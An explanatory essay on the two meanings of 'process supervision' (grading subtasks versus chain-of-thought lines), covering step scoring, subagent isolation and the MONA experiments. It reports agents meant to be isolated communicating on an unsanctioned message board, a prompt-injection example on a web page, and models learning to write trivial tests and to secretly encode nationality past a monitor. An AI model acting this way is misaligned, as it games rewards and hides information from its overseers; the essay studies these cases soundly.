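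### Scoring an agent's individual steps

A process reward model (PRM) can also score the actions of an agent, such as each search a subagent makes. Judging whether a search is correct is harder than judging whether a line of algebra is correct. Bhat, citing Xi and colleagues (2025), explains that the correctness of an agent's action usually "must be estimated from eventual outcomes".

Rollouts, which label steps in mathematics by finishing a partial solution several times, can provide such an estimate. If a subagent searches for "iron and thyroid medicine", the developer can have the team finish the task eight times from that point. If six of the answers are good, the search scores 0.75. But a pointless search would also score 0.75 if the team would have succeeded that often without it.

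A developer could correct for this by also running the team from just before the search and scoring the difference. That estimate is very noisy. Suppose a search raises the chance of a good answer from 50% to 60%, a true gain of 0.10. With eight runs from each point, the estimated gain has a standard error of √((0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)/8), or about 0.25, so a helpful search will often look harmful. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 196 runs from each point, and every run involves new searches.

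Such scores are process supervision in form, because each step gets its own grade. But they are derived entirely from final results, so they could reward misleading searches, as WebGPT's training on answer ratings could.

Bhat's own method checks steps against rules instead. It builds a program from ten kinds of components, one of which turns a request into an ordered list of tasks. Each component has a "contract" that its output must satisfy. Some contracts concern form, such as whether a tool call matches the tool's definition. Others require that names extracted from a text appear in it, or that a list of tasks covers the whole request. In the iron example, the contract on covering the whole request should reject a plan that omits the thyroid question.

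The method uses about 100 examples per task to learn which components to choose and how to arrange them. It works backwards from the correct final output to determine what kind of output each earlier component must have produced. The main model's weights never change, though some components contain small models that are trained.

On programming problems and conversations that require tools, models of about 30 billion parameters scored 27.8 points higher on average with this method than with reinforcement learning on the same budget. When Bhat replaced the backward search with random choices among programs whose parts fitted together, the median program's score fell from 65.6% to 17.5%. This suggests that the gain depended on how the method used information about each step, and that well-defined components were not enough.

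Bhat acknowledges that a task list can satisfy its contract and still be wrong, because the check that it covers the request relies partly on a trained model. The method also excludes tasks whose quality is a matter of judgement, such as summarising. A contract could confirm that a quotation in the iron report appears in the cited study, but not that the report weighs the evidence fairly.

### Isolation has to be enforced

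Subagents with separate contexts can still influence one another's work. If all three iron subagents can write to a shared folder, one can read another's notes, which then become part of its context. The same can happen through a shared memory, a website where agents can post, or a lead agent that copies one subagent's report into another's assignment. METR (2026) found in its August *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents "meant to be isolated from one another" had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

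The developer therefore has to control what each subagent can read, where it can write and which websites it can reach. To test these controls, the developer could put a random string in one subagent's context and search the other agents' logs for it. Finding the string would prove a leak, but the test would miss any leak that didn't include the string.

Enforced isolation matters most when agents read text from strangers. Language models don't reliably separate instructions from other text in their context, so an agent can follow a command hidden in a web page. This attack is called prompt injection. Syed and colleagues cite a test in which it succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent based on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Suppose a supplement seller's page contains the instruction "recommend our brand". If the subagents are isolated, the instruction can mislead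 the one that reads the page, but it can reach the lead agent only through that subagent's report, where a supervisor could notice it. If the subagents share a folder, the instruction could spread to the whole team without appearing in any report.

Isolation also has a drawback, since agents may do better when they share what they find. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), a physics study, agents that shared findings outperformed isolated agents with the same instructions, tools and quota. The study attributes this partly to agents combining and building on one another's discoveries. It compared swarms of up to 48 agents with pairs of isolated ones, so some of the advantage probably came from searching with more agents.

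Agreement between agents is less informative when they share their findings. If three isolated agents each have a 10% chance of wrongly reporting that iron is safe with thyroid medicine, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in one case out of 1,000. If the second and third agents copy the first agent's claim, all three will be wrong in one case out of ten. To tell these situations apart, a supervisor who sees three matching reports needs a record of what each agent read.

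## Why both came to be called process supervision

Much of the confusion goes back to a definition in *Supervise process, not outcomes*, a post that Ought published in April 2022. In it, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun wrote that process-based systems rest on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". The reasoning steps here are the pieces of the decomposition, though a reader today could easily take the phrase to mean grading the lines of a chain of thought. Stuhlmüller and Byun say the fundamental problem is reducing long tasks to "independently meaningful short-horizon tasks", which they identify with factored cognition. People can then demonstrate or grade those subtasks.

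Their examples fit this reading, and none of them involves grading the reasoning that one model writes on its way to an answer. A process-based search engine would break the question of whether a result is trustworthy into subquestions, such as whether the author is an expert in the field, with a module trained to answer each one. Some examples don't involve AI. Astronomers, for instance, expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its modules and deployment plan were well understood.

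### From Ought to the mathematics papers

Stuhlmüller and Byun gave most of the credit for any new ideas in their post to Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato, and Uesato commented on a draft. Later that year, Uesato and colleagues cited the post as a source for the distinction between process and outcomes. As far as they knew, theirs was the first empirical paper to discuss that distinction. In their experiments, a reasoning step was a line in one model's solution.

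Uesato and colleagues treated the supervision of reasoning steps as one case of a wider idea. In their second footnote, they explain that the distinction applies to "supervising any sequence of actions", and that they refer to reasoning steps because a model solving these word problems takes no other actions. They count OpenAI's book-summarising system as process-based, since people graded each summary in the tree. Collecting enough human judgements of whole-book summaries would have cost far too much. For WebGPT, the steps are interactions with a web browser. Uesato and colleagues also contrast their work with iterated amplification, which assumes an expert who can split hard problems into easier ones, because their own setting had no such procedure.

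Lightman and colleagues dropped the wider meaning in 2023. They define process supervision as feedback on each intermediate reasoning step, without mentioning splitting a task, and say that process reward models receive feedback on "each step in the chain-of-thought". They also describe the earlier paper as presenting two ways to train reward models, although Uesato and colleagues had also counted imitation of written solutions, which requires no reward model, as process-based.

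Lightman and colleagues cite Ought for the claim that process supervision is "inherently safer" because it rewards a good chain of thought directly instead of using outcomes as a proxy. Ought had made that argument, but its case for safety also depended on people understanding the role of each component and on limiting the computation they couldn't see. Grading each line of written reasoning provides neither, since one large network writes all the lines.

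Later papers often leave Ought out. OpenAI's announcement of the 2023 results lists Uesato and colleagues as the previous work. Korbak and colleagues cite the two mathematics papers when they introduce process supervision, and *VeriGate* cites the same two. Someone who looks up those citations finds two studies of written solutions and has to follow one more reference to learn that the idea began with task decomposition.

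| Text | What counts as the process | What receives the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ought, 2022 | Subtasks that make sense by themselves | The component that does each subtask |
| Uesato and colleagues, 2022 | Lines of a solution, as one example of a sequence of actions | The model that writes the solution, or a reward model |
| Lightman and colleagues, 2023 | Lines of a chain of thought | A reward model |
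| Korbak and colleagues, 2025 | The chain of thought, including its length and style | The model that writes it |

### Later texts that merge the meanings

*Process Oversight*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook from the French research centre CeSIA, repeats Ought's definition almost word for word but changes "reasoning steps" to "intermediate steps". It illustrates the definition with a mathematics problem in which someone checks every calculation. The chapter then defines task decomposition as breaking a task into subtasks, "each of which can be handled independently", and in the next sentence describes chain of thought as a technique within task decomposition.

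Other parts of the textbook separate the two more clearly. In the overview, CeSIA's account of task decomposition has its own section, before process oversight. To explain factored cognition, CeSIA describes agents that each summarise one chapter without needing to understand the whole book.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues also use a merged definition in *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (September 2026), a paper about judging whether a scene is dangerous. They distinguish a broad sense of process supervision from a narrow one. The broad sense includes ordinary language-model training, because the model learns from every next token. The narrow sense consists of task decomposition, intermediate oversight, and transparency with error correction. As evidence that the narrow kind works, they cite Lightman and colleagues,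 whose model had no subtasks to delegate.

Jiang and colleagues' system takes a written description of a scene, labels each clause as negative, neutral or positive for safety, and then rates the whole scene on a five-level scale. They present these stages as modular, like those of human perception, but the model reads the full description and all its earlier labels when it gives the final rating. In this respect, the system resembles a chain of thought more than a set of separate calls.

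Some writers use only the narrower meaning. *From Perception to Reasoning* (2025), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, calls chain of thought "the formal basis" for process-based supervision. It also counts a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning as a soft form of supervision, though a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. By contrast, *DAIS* (2026), which trains models on intermediate questions and answers, reviews chain-of-thought supervision and decomposition as separate lines of research.

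### Testing the reasons for a shared name

The word "step" makes the two practices sound more alike than they are. *DeepTool* (2026) trains a model that alternates between reasoning and using tools. It "decomposes" an expert's record into "independent" training examples, one for each step. If a record has four steps, the fourth example contains the original question and the first three steps. The examples are independent because the earlier steps always come from the expert, so a mistake the model makes at step two can't affect its training on step three. In factored cognition, a worker on an independent subtask wouldn't need to see the earlier steps.

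A shared aim better explains the shared name. Ought wanted AI to help with work whose results come too late or cost too much to measure, such as forecasts over decades, policy decisions and theoretical research. Uesato and colleagues similarly concluded that process feedback suits tasks without a reliable and complete measure of success, while outcome feedback suits tasks that have one.

The mathematics experiments, however, used problems with known answers, and Lightman and colleagues showed those answers to their labelers. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well people can grade steps when nobody knows the answer.

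The method needs to change for long-form writing, which is closer to the tasks that motivated the idea. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) points out that a passage can have many good versions, so a grader can't simply mark it right or wrong. The paper instead rewards the quality of each passage, and identifies how finely to divide the text as a central difficulty. A line break in an essay doesn't necessarily mark a useful unit.

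Some chains of thought consist of subquestions and answers, the same format as the log of a factored system. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call this "chain-of-thought decomposition" when the model writes everything in one call, and "factored decomposition" when it answers each subquestion in a new context. The distinction matters because, in their experiment, the subquestion format alone made the model more vulnerable to a wrong hint, while separate contexts made it less vulnerable.

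The two lines of research also have people in common. Christiano and Jan Leike worked on the book summaries, and Leike later worked on the 2023 mathematics paper, which Uesato gave feedback on. Courses have also taught the topics together. A 2023 unit from BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, covers chain-of-thought prompting and a method that divides problems more explicitly, with factored cognition as optional reading. These connections help explain how the name spread, but they aren't evidence that findings about one practice apply to the other.

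### When the shared name does no harm

A writer can safely use one name for feedback on subtasks and feedback on lines of reasoning when arguing against rewarding outcomes alone, because both help with the same two problems. A reward for the final result can reinforce a mistake that happened to precede success, and it doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong.

Even this general argument has a limit, because a model can learn to use one graded step to make a later one easier. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a model that wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. The tests earned a reward if they were correct, whether or not they covered the problem well. The program earned a reward based on those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial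 to pass.

Suppose correct tests earn 1 point and passing them earns another. If the program passes thorough tests half the time, writing them leads to an average total of 1.5 points. Trivial tests lead to 2 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because it credits the first step with rewards that arrive later:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning, first step: reward for the tests + expected reward for the program
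- MONA, first step: reward for the tests + the overseer's advance judgement of how useful they will be

If the overseer gives thorough tests 0.5 for usefulness and trivial tests 0, MONA gives thorough tests 1.5 points and trivial tests 1, so training favours the thorough ones. In the experiment, the model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward than the other model but wrote better programs, as measured by separate high-quality tests.

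MONA, Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision, doesn't depend on whether the steps are subtasks or lines of reasoning. Byrnes writes in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* that clearing up his misunderstanding of it took a 7,000-word comment thread.

### When it misleads

The shared name causes confusion when someone cites the mathematics results as evidence for factored cognition. The CeSIA chapter comes close to doing this. It reports that process supervision beat outcome supervision on mathematics problems, then cautiously suggests it might similarly produce better-aligned results in long-term planning or decision making. OpenAI said in 2023 that nobody knew how far its results would generalise beyond mathematics.

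Some of the evidence from the mathematics studies may also apply to task decompositions, since a label that locates a mistake contains more information than a failing grade for the whole, and this should also hold for a list of sub-answers. But those studies don't show that people can split a hard task well, that a worker can do one piece without seeing the rest, or that correct pieces will fit together. In the lidar project, for example, a reward model's skill at finding errors in algebra is no evidence that two separate calls will choose a laser and a detector that work together. That evidence has to come from experiments with actual subtasks, such as the book summaries.

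A reader can also wrongly assume that the steps in a chain of thought are isolated from one another, as subtasks are. The CeSIA chapter's description of chain of thought as a kind of task decomposition could easily suggest this, though the chapter doesn't say it. A subtask run in a separate call that never receives a loan applicant's nationality can't use it directly, whereas every step in a chain of thought that begins with the full application can.

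Separate steps don't guarantee this protection either if training rewards them for later results. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model rewrote loan applications and then decided whether to accept them, while a monitor checked for references to nationality. Nationality affected how well the simulated loans performed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to secretly encode nationality in the rewritten applications, so that it could still influence the decision.

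Warnings about one kind of process supervision, like results, can be misapplied to the other. When Korbak and colleagues write that process supervision may make reasoning less faithful, they mean training that directly shapes the chain of thought. A developer who grades only sub-answers isn't doing this, though the training may still affect private reasoning indirectly. Korbak and colleagues also think that some forms of process supervision might improve alignment enough to justify a small loss of monitorability, so they don't object to all grading of reasoning text.

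### Questions that identify the meaning

Many papers use the term without saying which practice they mean, but the description of the method usually settles it:

| Question | Answer for decomposition supervision | Answer for reasoning-text supervision |
|---|---|---|
| What ends a step? | A worker or call returns a result | A line break, or another division of one model's text |
| What could the model read during the step? | The subtask and whatever came with it | The original question and everything written since |
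| Can the grader mark the split itself? | Yes, by judging whether the subtasks cover the question | Only if the model happened to write out a plan |
| What would a different grade change? | How a component does its subtask, or how the system divides tasks | How a model writes its reasoning, or how a reward model scores it |

Step scores also differ in whether the grader judged the step itself or looked at what happened afterwards. Uesato and colleagues note that a person who scores intermediate steps may be judging them by their results. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such scores from MONA's advance judgements, which rules out several automatic ways of labelling steps. A paper may therefore call its method process supervision because every step gets a score, even if all the scores come from final outcomes.

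Some methods don't fit either column. In *DeepTool*, for example, each step consists of reasoning and an action, and the model can read the whole history. The reward depends on whether the action matches the expert's, but the reasoning can differ. *DeepTool* therefore supervises a sequence of actions in one context, which fits the footnote by Uesato and colleagues but not Lightman and colleagues' definition.
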